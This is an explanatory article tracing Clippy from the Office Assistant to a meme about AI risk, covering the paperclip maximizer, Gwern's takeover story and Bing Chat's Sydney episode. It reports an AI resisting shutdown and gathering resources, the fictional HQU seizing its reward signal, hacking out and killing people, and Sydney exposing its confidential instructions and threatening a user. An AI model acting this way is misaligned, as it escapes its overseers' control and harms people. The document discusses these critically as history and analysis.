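# Clippy's return as a meme in the age of AI chatbots

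## Clippy, the paperclip maximizer and the 2021 emoji

Clippy is the popular name of Clippit, an animated paperclip with large eyes and heavy eyebrows that Microsoft added to Office in 1997. It was the default face of the Office Assistant, a help feature that offered tips, often unsolicited. Many users disliked it, and Microsoft removed the feature in 2007. Since 2021 the character has returned as an emoji, an insult for AI chatbots, a protest image and a hidden joke in Microsoft's own AI software.

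The paperclip maximizer is a philosophical thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which harms people because they are in the way or made of useful matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003 to show how a very capable machine could be dangerous without malice. At first it had almost nothing in common with Microsoft's paperclip, a weak program that did a small job badly.

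### How the Office Assistant worked

Microsoft built the Assistant because its programs had become hard to use. Each version of Word and Excel added commands, and customers wrote in asking for features that the software already had. In *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir of working on Office, Steven Sinofsky recalls that people with a problem usually asked the one colleague who had mastered the program. His team wanted the software to provide the same help. Users would type questions in their own words, the program would use their recent actions to identify mistakes, and a friendly character would deliver the advice. Bill Gates called the character a clown from the earliest demonstrations onward.

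The method for following a user's actions came from Lumière, a project that Microsoft's research division started in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), the online edition of a 1998 paper, describes how the researchers first tested whether human experts could do the job. They gave people with different levels of skill a set of tasks in Excel and put experts in another room, where the experts could watch the user's screen and type advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental program. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Users often took bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned, which the expert then read as a sign that the guess had been right. With practice, the experts grew more cautious about giving advice.

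These sessions gave the researchers a list of signs that someone might need help, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity or undoing the last step. They built the signs into a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. For each possible goal, experts estimated how likely a user with that goal would be to show each sign. Bayes's rule then runs the estimate backwards:

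P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable the better it explains what the user has just done and the more common it was to begin with. Older actions counted for less. For some signs, the researchers set a half-life measured in the user's later actions. The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and could also use about 600 terms from typed questions.

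The prototype also computed the probability that the user would welcome help. It offered help unprompted only when this probability passed a threshold that the user set with a slider. In one demonstration, a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window appeared with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the offer did not return until the likely topics had changed.

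Little of this reached customers. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant in Office 97 covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but in less depth. It kept no lasting profile of users and did not estimate their skill. It looked only at the last few simple actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. It also no longer acted on the probability that someone wanted help.

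The Bayesian part ran only when the user asked for help, and it could be useful then. In an earlier Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky gives the example of someone who chose Print, cancelled and chose Print again. Clicking the character would then bring up help with printing. For unsolicited tips, the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the researchers heard of this plan and worried that it would distract people.

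Under the best-known rule, the Assistant appeared when a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return. It remarked that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Accepting led to a complicated series of forms with options that, by Sinofsky's account, mostly went unused, while users who declined got the same offer with their next letter. The offer appeared whether or not the user was stuck, and typing "Dear" is poor evidence that someone is.

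The two camps later disagreed about why the assistant failed. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence of the time could not handle the number of commands in Office and the number of moments when the assistant might step in. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. The evidence supports the researcher on the letter prompt, since a simple rule produced it and Sinofsky himself calls it the mistake. It is much less clear whether people would have liked the full Lumière system, because human experts who could see the whole screen had trouble guessing what people wanted, and Microsoft never released the complete version to millions of users.

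### Why people disliked it

People made four complaints about the Assistant throughout its life, and critics of later assistants have repeated all of them. The most common was that it interrupted. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from a society of historians of computing, compares the Assistant to a roommate who starts talking without noticing that the other person is busy. The post contrasts it with the red line that Word draws under a misspelled word, which is just as automatic but which the writer can leave until ready.

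Clippy also didn't learn from its users. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Clifford Nass complains that it kept offering to help with letters however often a user refused, and never picked up anyone's name or preferences. Nass was a Stanford professor whose research on how people treat computers as social beings had helped inspire the Assistant, so he was judging a product based partly on his own ideas. He also complains that when a user rephrased a question after an unhelpful reply, Clippy gave the same canned answer again.

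The last complaint, that it was hard to switch off, has the weakest factual basis of the four. Forbes ASAP's *Feature Creature* (1998) acknowledged that users could turn off almost all of Word's uninvited help, but said that many could not work out how. A column that Microsoft (2011) published for software developers argued that a right-click had always been enough and that the whole uproar was about the default state of one checkbox. But the same column pointed out that few users ever change a default, which tends to support the complaint. Faults in the early versions also sometimes brought the character back after a user had dismissed it.

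The fullest study of why people disliked Clippy is Swartz's undergraduate thesis. *Why People Hate the Paperclip* combined a review of theory, interviews with Word users and an experiment at Stanford. Swartz asked whether the idea behind Clippy was bad or Microsoft had carried it out badly. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he concluded that both were true. He compared users' reactions to different on-screen helpers and found that they could depend on what a program called its helper, whether the helper looked like a character, and whether it followed ordinary manners. He identified Clippy's unprompted offer to help with letters as the main fault. Some of the people he interviewed found Clippy helpful or entertaining.

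His interviews also showed that users were confused about what the Assistant was. The blog post *About why people hate Clippy* (2009) quotes the passage. Beginners, its intended users, were unsure what it was supposed to do. More experienced users blamed it for things that Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Microsoft's design team had encouraged this mistake by having the character deliver routine messages too, such as asking whether to save a file. So some of the anger at Clippy was really anger at Word. The *Forbes ASAP* columnist made a similar point at the time. She minded the cartoon less than a program that turned her text into an outline because she had typed "A."

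Sinofsky remembers the Assistant as the most heavily tested feature his team had yet built, and says that people in the trials often praised it. But Office Watch, a site for Office users, says that anyone who used the trial version of Word 97 for any length of time hated it. Both accounts may be right. *Clippy, the underappreciated icon we never knew we'd miss* (Torres, 2017) quotes Swartz's warning that a single test of an interface can miss what makes it annoying. A talking paperclip can be charming for an afternoon, but the people with the trial version had it for weeks. They were also more expert than the shoppers and home users Microsoft had asked.

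The same doubt applies to the one reported cure. In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass to show that Clippy could be improved. He left its help as it was and changed its manners. When an answer failed, his version expressed anger on the user's behalf and opened an e-mail of complaint to Microsoft. All 25 people he showed it to liked it. That is decent evidence that much of the hatred was social, but their first reactions don't show how they would have felt by the fiftieth letter. Microsoft did not adopt the idea.

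Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007. To promote Office XP, the company ran a joke website about Clippy losing its job, which drew some 22 million page views, according to Computerwoche. A video game, an April Fools' Day revival and a set of chat stickers followed between 2011 and 2019.

Other people also kept the character alive, and had begun comparing newer software to it before chatbots were common. In *Hi, My Name Is Clippy*, Ingram (2016) wrote that when Microsoft promoted "bots" at a conference that year, everyone of a certain age thought of the paperclip. In *Intelligent Failures*, Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) gathered 1,148 Clippy memes from five websites, 340 of them unique. The team, which included Nancy Baym of Microsoft Research, argued that Clippy suited jokes about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa because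 it was an early digital assistant that had failed to assist. In the memes, Clippy is good at helping people express contempt or harm themselves, but nearly useless for anything else. The sample can't establish how many of the people making these jokes were thinking of Siri.

### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom published an essay on the ethics of advanced AI while Clippy was still part of Office. In it, he imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, whose programmers had mistakenly made paperclip production its top goal. The AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

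The argument rests on two claims, which Bostrom later named and developed. One is that intelligence does not determine goals. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach an end, and that skill can serve almost any end. A machine might understand that its makers wanted something other than paperclips, but this would give it a reason to change course only if it already cared about what they wanted. This is the reply to the objection, sometimes raised, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips are silly.

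The other claim is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine can usually achieve more of its goal with more energy, materials and computing power, and less if someone switches it off or rewrites that goal. So a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to gather resources and resist being stopped, although nobody gave it either aim. Humans need some of those resources to live and are also likely to try to switch it off, so its plan harms them even though harm is not the purpose.

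Bostrom has argued that even a machine told to make only a hundred paperclips would have reason to keep using resources after making them, because a strict maximizer would still gain by rechecking its count and guarding against error. The thought experiment assumes that an AI will pursue its goal this single-mindedly, so its relevance to real systems depends largely on whether they will too. It shows that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, but it does not estimate how likely a disaster is.

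Many readers took the paperclip story to be about an AI explicitly instructed to make paperclips, according to a historical note on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. On that reading, people asked for the wrong thing. In the version told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who did much to spread the idea, the makers train the system to do something sensible, but the training leaves it with a strange inner goal, which it happens to satisfy best by filling space with tiny shapes that look a bit like paperclips. Better instructions would prevent the first failure but not the second. In both cases the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended.

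There is no good evidence that Microsoft's Clippy inspired the paperclip example, although the date makes it seem possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a site where people have long discussed AI risk, explains that paperclips were chosen as an arbitrary goal because nobody is likely to build a machine to pursue it and it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Readers made the connection to Clippy. The wiki's address for "Clippy" led to the entry on the maximizer, and fiction writers and journalists later used the nickname for dangerous AI.

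The comparison between Clippy and the paperclip maximizer is loose. Clippy followed a rule that fired when someone typed "Dear". It did not pursue letter-writing as a goal, and it had no plan to keep itself running. Both, however, act without regard for what the person in front of them wants.

### The 2021 emoji

Microsoft's own revival of the character was unrelated to this. On 14 July 2021 the company posted a picture of Clippy on Twitter and promised to replace the paperclip emoji in Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office, with Clippy if the post got 20,000 likes. The post quickly passed that number. A day later Microsoft announced that it would make the change as part of a redesign of about 1,800 emoji, which it had been working on for a year.

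Those dates make it doubtful that the vote decided anything, though the public's enthusiasm was real. The new paperclip belonged to a set of 1,800 redrawn emoji that designers had been working on long before anyone could like the post. Microsoft could conceivably have dropped the design if the post had drawn little response, but it had set a target that a company with millions of followers was very unlikely to miss.

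The 2021 emoji brought back Clippy's face without its behaviour. An emoji can't interrupt anyone or repeat an offer, and it appears only when someone chooses it, so none of the four old complaints applied. The people who pressed "like" were approving a drawing they remembered, often from a parent's or a school's computer. Their likes are weak evidence of whether they wanted an assistant like Clippy again.

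The emoji reached Windows 11 in November 2021. Microsoft had shown glossy 3D designs in July, but the emoji it released was flat, which disappointed some people who had been waiting for it.

Most people who use the paperclip emoji have never seen Clippy in it, because the picture depends on the device or app displaying it. The Unicode standard, which gives every written character a number so that different computers can exchange text, lists 📎 as "paperclip". A message carries only that number, and the receiving device or app supplies the picture. Apple, Google and Microsoft each draw their own, so when someone sends Clippy from a Windows 11 computer to an iPhone, the recipient sees an ordinary paperclip. Twitter, where the vote took place, also used its own drawings, so the winning design did not show there either. Conversely, on Windows 11, in programs that use Microsoft's emoji designs,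 every 📎 has Clippy's eyes, whether the sender meant an attached file or, as some people soon would, a warning about AI.

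## 2022 and 2023: Gwern's story, Bing Chat and the paperclip as a sign of AI risk

Readers of the forum LessWrong had been calling the paperclip maximizer "Clippy" for more than a decade by the time Microsoft gave its paperclip emoji eyes. The nickname began as an in-joke and reached more people in 2022 through a short story by Gwern. A year later, Microsoft released Bing Chat, which seemed to many people to fit both meanings of the name, the Office assistant and the paperclip maximizer.

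### A nickname on LessWrong

The earliest known uses are in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). A later LessWrong repost dates the original to 4 September 2008, before the site opened, and the comments probably followed within days. Yudkowsky imagined people playing a hundred rounds of a game against a paperclip maximizer, with human lives at stake for one side and paperclips for the other. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

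The commenters needed a short name for the opponent. One asked how likely Clippy was to cooperate in the first round, and told readers not to answer by imagining what they would do in its place. Another wrote "Clippit", Microsoft's official name for the character, so at least one of them had Office in mind. But the Clippy in these comments is an unfamiliar, calculating opponent whose next move matters a great deal, and it has none of the Assistant's faults.

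Someone later opened an account in the character's name. The account's page, *User:Clippy*, includes an encryption key created in April 2011, so the role-play had begun by then. The page uses lowercase "clippy" for any paperclip maximizer. It defines a paperclip as a wire bent inward three times that can hold several sheets of paper without damaging them, which rules out filling space with clips too small to use. The character denied being a human or a joke, and admitted it wasn't clever enough to improve itself rapidly. In one exchange it considered calling every other user "they", because it assumed everyone would want more than one copy of themselves to exist.

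The account also advertised a humanoid robot for hire. Under *Help me transition to human society*, one person wondered whether metal objects would be safe around it, and another complained that Yudkowsky would have written a stranger and less human character. Some users suspected that a regular member was using the account to insult people without harming their own reputation. The account already mixed Microsoft's paperclip with the one associated with AI risk, and one reader who liked the joke advised dropping the Microsoft material and keeping to ethics and hints about scrap metal.

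LessWrong's wiki also lists a Facebook page, *Clippius Maximus*, that commented on current events as Clippy. Many more people encountered the idea through *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz that doesn't include Microsoft's character. The player is an AI that starts by making one paperclip per click and ends by using up the universe.

### A program that decides it might be Clippy

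In March 2022, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, published a story that combined Clippy with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that pursues making paperclips at any expense to humans. Its title, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, parodies the Office Assistant's offer to help with a letter. Branwen wanted to show how an AI might take over very quickly using only kinds of techniques researchers already knew.

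A researcher at a fictional company starts an overnight experiment called HQU, which searches for better learning programs by trial and error. The experiment is small enough that the safety reporting rules don't apply. HQU develops a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and works out that the reward it is trained to increase comes from another piece of software, which it might be able to control. It breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency to rent computers, and spreads to a billion devices. Within a month it has killed nearly everyone.

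HQU's goal throughout is a higher reward score, not paperclips, and it knows that its makers would call its method cheating. The name "Clippy" comes from one of its training texts, an old web page about AIs that turn on their makers, written as a dialogue with an evil AI of that name. To predict the next word, HQU has to model how Clippy thinks, and it notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy.

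That is one chance in 100,000, but HQU expects an enormous reward from taking over. If failure carried no penalty, the gamble would be worth taking if the reward were more than 100,000 times the reward for ordinary work. One reader proposed calling this "Clippy's Wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies belief in God.

HQU's choices start to shift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It then treats those choices as evidence about what it is, applying to itself the rule that Microsoft's researchers had used to infer an Excel user's goal from a series of clicks. Its estimate of the probability that it is Clippy rises to 0.1% and keeps climbing. This reasoning is faulty, since HQU acted like Clippy only because it was already considering the idea, so its actions provide very little new evidence. The story presents this belief, which drives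 the plot, as a delusion.

In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine a bad goal, whereas Branwen's program adopts a role from people's warnings about AI in its training data. The company had censored politically sensitive terms from that data, but nobody had thought to block "paperclip".

### What readers objected to

The LessWrong discussion of the story had 121 comments. One reader described Clippy as "an amalgamation of the annoying word bot" and a robot that covers the world in paperclips. Another suggested adding a picture of Clippy speaking the title line. Branwen had already been looking for a good picture of an evil Clippy without finding one.

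Many of the objections concerned technical detail. Almost every sentence of the original text linked to a research paper or news item. Some readers found this impressive, but one accused Branwen of overwhelming readers with references. Another, who had read many of the papers, still couldn't work out how HQU was built. Branwen wanted people to read the story first as invented jargon and then discover how much of it was real, and so built a reading mode that hides the links until the reader reaches the end or points at one.

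A cryptography researcher objected to the theft. In the story, HQU finds a rounding error in a currency built on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The researcher said that no working system of this kind uses the approximate arithmetic that produces such errors, because a proof that now takes a second might then take minutes or hours. Branwen replied that the mistake was deliberate, and that cryptocurrency projects regularly make mistakes just as foolish. The researcher was probably right about well-designed systems, but the theft would require only one badly designed system.

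The objection about the physical world is harder to answer. Several readers asked how a program could build nanomachines without factories, and why people wouldn't simply switch off the internet and the power stations. Branwen replied in the thread that the story also includes engineered plagues and nuclear war, that Russia had failed to cut off even Ukraine's internet, and that a few computers need far less electricity than a civilization does. One critic accepted that the AI could kill everyone but doubted that it could survive afterwards, since it would have to keep mines, power plants and chip factories running with whatever robots already existed. That seems a fair criticism of the timetable, but it is less reassuring about safety because the critic still accepts that everyone could die.

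Other readers questioned HQU's motive. One asked why HQU didn't conclude from hopeful writing about AI that it was a friendly system. It could have tried behaving well first, since the rewards of a takeover would still be available later. Another reader answered that HQU estimated that a takeover would score higher. If so, HQU gets a plan from the old web page, and it hardly matters whether it thinks it is Clippy, because seizing control of the reward would score just as high either way.

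The story itself was now a text about a murderous AI called Clippy, posted on a public website where companies gather training data. One reader asked Branwen to block automated copying and have the Internet Archive remove its copies. Another suggested flooding the web with plausible stories about friendly AI. A third wrote a long mock announcement, apparently addressed to a future model, insisting that an AI in training was far more likely to be CelestAI, a character from *My Little Pony* fan fiction who wants to satisfy human values.

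Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later tested the serious idea behind these jokes, that what models read about AI can affect how they act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The models chose misaligned answers more often after extra text about bad behaviour, while extra text about good behaviour cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The results support this premise of Branwen's story, but not its sudden moment of self-recognition. They also come from small models answering test questions.

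### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its Bing search engine, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users found that its internal code name was Sydney and that long conversations could make it behave strangely.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them online. When he later asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found what he had done and called him a threat to its integrity. In another reply it said its rules mattered more than not harming him. Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours and asked it to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. Its replies included fantasies about hacking computers and spreading false information. It then declared its love for Roose and told him he was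 unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, it helped him and then returned to the subject of love.

Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the system or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, the day after Roose's article appeared, it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It loosened the limits within a week.

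Journalists compared the chatbot to Clippy throughout those weeks, but they meant different things by it. Those covering the launch described Bing Chat as a more capable Clippy, the assistant Microsoft had been trying to build in the 1990s. The comparison was fair as far as language went, because Bing Chat could follow an ordinary question and respond to a rephrased one, which the Office Assistant could not. Bing Chat also responded only when people opened it and typed something, so the most common complaint about Clippy, that it interrupted people, didn't apply.

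After Sydney's strange conversations came out, *Fast Company* compared it with Clippy, describing Clippy as annoying and the new assistant as alarming. They shared the fault of persistence. Sydney kept declaring its love for Roose after he had turned it down, much as Clippy had kept offering unwanted help with letters. But Sydney's declarations made people worry about what it might want, which Clippy's offers had never done.

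*Laptop Mag* used the comparison for a personality that people missed after Microsoft curbed it. Some users campaigned to "free Sydney" and complained that the restricted version was dull. People grew fond of Sydney within days of losing it, much faster than the years it took with Clippy. But most of those who missed Sydney had only read its conversations with other people, and its rudeness was easier to enjoy when it was aimed at someone else.

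The episode also reached people who worried about AI risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, collected examples on LessWrong and described the chatbot as blatantly misaligned. Sydney plainly behaved in ways Microsoft had not intended, but it is less clear that it was pursuing a goal of its own, which "misaligned" usually implies. It also differed from a paperclip maximizer, which is competent and single-minded and would have good reason to hide its plans from a newspaper columnist. Sydney described its supposed plans to anyone who kept it talking, contradicted itself, and could do little beyond searching the web and writing replies.

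Sydney was closer to Branwen's HQU in that it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and Roose had asked about a machine's hidden dark side, a subject on which its training data probably contained plenty of fiction. This explanation is plausible, though Microsoft never published enough about the system to settle it. It is only partly reassuring, because a model that can also send e-mail or move money could do real damage while playing a part.

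### The paperclip as a badge

By 2023, a paperclip could refer to the end of the world without explanation. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2023 that an employee of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had sent thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's spiral logo to its San Francisco offices the year before as a prank. The newspaper described the prank as a jab suggesting that OpenAI's approach to safety could lead to human extinction. The joke depended on the thought experiment, which people working at an AI company in San Francisco could be expected to know.

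On social media, some people put 📎 in their posts or beside their names to show that they took AI risk seriously. Others used it to make fun of those people, often replying to a warning with only the emoji. Readers can't tell from the symbol alone which meaning someone intends. Since August 2025, people have also used Clippy as a profile picture to protest how technology companies treat their customers.

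The paperclip had a rival symbol in the shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the model that emerges from training on vast amounts of text, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite. Tetraspace meant that such a system thinks in a way people don't understand, not that it is necessarily evil. After Roose published his conversation with Sydney, an AI researcher congratulated him on glimpsing the shoggoth.

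The shoggoth suits Sydney better than the paperclip, which stands for a machine that pursues the wrong goal very well. The shoggoth represents the worry that nobody knows what is behind a chatbot's pleasant manner, and Sydney's had lapsed in February 2023. But the shoggoth needs some explaining and, unlike the paperclip, has no emoji.

Critics have often used the paperclip to argue that fears about AI are silly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the scenario self-defeating. He argued that it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that excels at everything except understanding what it was asked to do. Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts in *Let's make paperclips!* that such an AI might seize the resources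 people need, but suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

The usual reply to Pinker is Bostrom's point that an AI can understand a request without caring about it. Microsoft had tested its chatbot on users before the launch, but the chatbot's behavior in long conversations still surprised the company. This weakens the claim that competent engineers would notice a problem in time. Microsoft did fix much of the problem within days, but it could do so because Sydney had no means of resisting. A safety researcher would reply to Arun that a richer world doesn't help people who have died.

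Branwen also uses the story to answer a different dismissal, the claim that software only imitates thought. Just before the end, the narrator concedes that the AI only fake-plans, fake-learns and fake-thinks, then adds that the deaths are real. When a reader asked whether the concession was sincere, Branwen said it was mockery. On this view, a lack of consciousness makes a machine less dangerous only if it prevents the machine from doing something it would need to do to cause harm.

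## 2023 to 2026: Copilot compared with Clippy

Outside debates about AI risk, "Clippy" still meant a Microsoft helper that gets in the way. From 2023, people applied the name to Copilot, Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, including a chatbot and an assistant inside the Office programs.

### Who made the comparison

Microsoft announced Copilot for Office in March 2023. In the first demonstrations, the AI features had been scattered around the programs, such as a button in Word that turned an outline into a rough draft. According to reporting quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, felt that something was missing and pushed the teams to combine the features into one assistant pinned to the side of each program. Office again had a single named helper beside the document, so the comparison with Clippy was hard to avoid.

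Some early comparisons were friendly. When Microsoft showed a Copilot for Windows in May 2023, SPYSCAPE's *The Future of AI Computing* (2023) called it the return of Clippy but predicted that it would be far more helpful than annoying. The prediction was based on a demonstration in which Copilot helped plan a fishing trip.

The best-known argument against the comparison came from Gates, in his November 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. Gates predicted that within five years everyone online could have an AI "agent", and asked why people would accept one after rejecting Clippy. He answered that "Clippy was a bot, not an agent". By his definition, a bot works in one program, steps in when someone types a particular word or asks for help, and remembers nothing between uses. An agent works across programs, learns a person's habits and makes suggestions before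 anyone asks.

Gates's definition of a bot fits Clippy well, including the detail that it steps in when the user types a particular word. But the essay doesn't defend Copilot as it was in 2023, because Gates considered the copilots of the time a step short of agents. People had disliked Clippy's unrequested help most, and an agent would offer such help far more often, though Gates wrote that users would choose how and when it stepped in. He also had a financial interest in the prediction. VentureBeat pointed out that he had already invested in personal AI and did not mention this in the essay.

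Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that Copilot was "basically the new Microsoft Clippy" and that customers had got no value from it. Rogelberg (2024) observed in *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft’s Copilot AI tool as the next ‘Clippy’* that the criticism suited Salesforce, which had just launched a rival called Agentforce. A month later Benioff wrote on X that Copilot didn't work, wasn't accurate and was "more like Clippy 2.0". Fisher (2026) reported in *Benioff Calls Copilot “Clippy 2.0”… Again, Says Slackbot Solves Customer Context Gaps* that he was still using the phrase in February 2026, this time while advertising Slackbot, an assistant that Salesforce had built on Anthropic's model Claude.

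By November 2026 Copilot users could choose Claude as well, according to buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026). The two products can therefore run on the same family of models, so any lasting difference between them has to come from the software and data around the model. Benioff's 2024 complaint was about wrong answers Copilot gave at the time, so it is poor evidence about Copilot two years later.

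Microsoft responded to different parts of the criticism. Jamie Teevan, its chief scientist, said in September 2024 that the company wanted to avoid building another nagging assistant, and that customers would get more from Copilot once they learned to use it well. After Benioff's October post, Microsoft referred Fortune (2024) to customer figures that included nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies. When Windows users later objected to plans to put AI agents in the operating system, Mustafa Suleyman, then in charge of Copilot, answered that he had grown up playing *Snake* on a Nokia phone. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO pushes back against critics after recent Windows AI backlash*, he found it "mindblowing" that anyone was unimpressed by a computer that could hold a fluent conversation. This did not answer anyone who was impressed by Copilot but did not want it in the taskbar.

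Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (30 November 2026) makes the case about consent most directly, complaining that Copilot now pops up in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook with "the same uninvited enthusiasm". It counts Clippy's age from November 1996, when Microsoft sent Office 97 to be manufactured; customers could buy it in January 1997. The article also lists Microsoft's explanations for Clippy's failure, in which the company never conceded that the complaints were justified. Microsoft said in 1997 that the people complaining weren't typical users, in 2001 that Office had become too easy to need an assistant, and in 2016 that Clippy had been ahead of its time.

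Only the last excuse matters for Copilot, because it implies that the idea was sound and only the technology was missing. But Office Watch is a little unfair in treating Microsoft's people as if they all agreed. Sinofsky, for example, has called the letter prompt a mistake.

### The four complaints, applied to Copilot

People complained that Clippy interrupted them, never learned, gave canned answers and was hard to switch off. Copilot does much better on two of these points.

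Copilot writes each reply afresh, as Bing Chat did, which is a clear improvement on Clippy's canned answers. Endicott (2026), in *Copilot and Gemini crushed Microsoft Editor in my month‑long proofreading test*, ran articles through Copilot, Google's Gemini and Word's own checker for a month. The two AI tools caught mistakes that Word missed, and Endicott switched to them for proofreading. This is one journalist's experience with one task, but Clippy never did anything comparable, and Endicott had asked for the AI tools' help.

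Copilot's usage figures are a limited measure of its quality. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) puts Microsoft 365 Copilot at 30 million paid seats, or single-person licences, in July 2026. Employers buy most such licences, and may buy them for staff who rarely open the program. When people choose a chatbot for themselves, most pick something other than Copilot. Its consumer version had about 38.5 million monthly users by one estimate, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT.

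Unlike Clippy, Copilot also adapts to its users. Microsoft gave the chatbot a longer memory and more personalization, which Big Technology's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* describes as an attempt to make it feel like a companion. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can draw on open tabs and browsing history. An assistant can learn about people only by watching them, which creates a problem Clippy never had. A columnist for TechCentral.ie complained of never being sure what Copilot had access to at any moment. An assistant that remembers a user's projects also doesn't necessarily remember that the user has declined its help, and Clippy's failure to remember this was what annoyed Nass.

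Whether Copilot interrupts users as Clippy did depends on the version. The chatbot waits for someone to type. In Office, the assistant appears mostly as buttons and prompt boxes, which are closer to Word's red underline than to a talking paperclip. Critics still find them intrusive. The *TechCentral.ie* column describes a prompt bar that uses every pause to try to sell something.

Microsoft has since been moving towards assistants that act on their own initiative. In December 2023 Nadella told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the company had designed "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a person in control and every result treated as a first draft. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced Scout, an always-on agent that reads e-mail and calendars and automates responses. Curry (2026), in *Microsoft’s New AI Agent Brings ‘Always-On’ Automation to Microsoft 365*, called it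 Clippy's spiritual successor. By September, Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade*, described Copilot itself as a persistent workplace agent, and one part of the new design was called Autopilot internally. Scout is supposed to earn more freedom as its user comes to trust it. If that works, it may interrupt less than Clippy did, but it will also do more without asking, and any unwanted e-mails it sends will be harder to deal with than Clippy's interruptions were.

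People can switch Copilot off in Office. In 2025 Microsoft added an "Enable Copilot" checkbox to the options of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, though users had to clear it separately in each program. Clippy's defenders could point to a similar setting in 1997. In November 2026 *Office Watch* still thought its readers needed instructions for turning Copilot off. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365* that businesses can buy Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription from December 2026. This doesn't help people who want Office without Copilot. The UK's competition authority has also opened an investigation that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot.

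Better models have largely dealt with the complaints about learning and canned answers, which were about ability. The other two complaints were about consent. A better model may guess more accurately when someone is stuck, but even a correct guess breaks their concentration without their consent. "It's just Clippy" is therefore a weak criticism of what Copilot can do, but a reasonable one of how Microsoft has distributed it.

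### When people welcome help they didn't ask for

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested reactions to unrequested help in two experiments in which American workers read a short scenario and reported how they would react. In the first, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, some asked for help and others received an unexpected offer, either from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". On average, people reported feeling more threatened when ChatGPT offered help unasked (2.70) than when they had requested it (2.37). Taylor's unrequested offer scored 2.83, about the same as ChatGPT's, so the reaction wasn't specific to software.

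The second experiment used a scenario closer to Clippy, with an invented PowerPoint assistant. Its 571 participants were split into three groups. The first group asked the assistant for help. The second saw a message offering help and asking whether to proceed. For the third, the assistant had already drafted a presentation without asking.

| What the assistant did | Sense of threat | Willingness to accept help |
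|---|---|---|
| Helped on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered, then waited for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Produced a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Asking permission did not clearly make unrequested help less threatening, since the small difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. Clippy always asked politely and still came across as intrusive, though designers often treat a polite question as the cure for intrusive software. Asking probably doesn't work because the offer itself implies that the person needs help.

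The effect was small, however. In the second experiment, the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation in how threatened people felt. Participants also imagined a first encounter with an assistant, so the experiments couldn't test whether people get used to one or grow to hate it.

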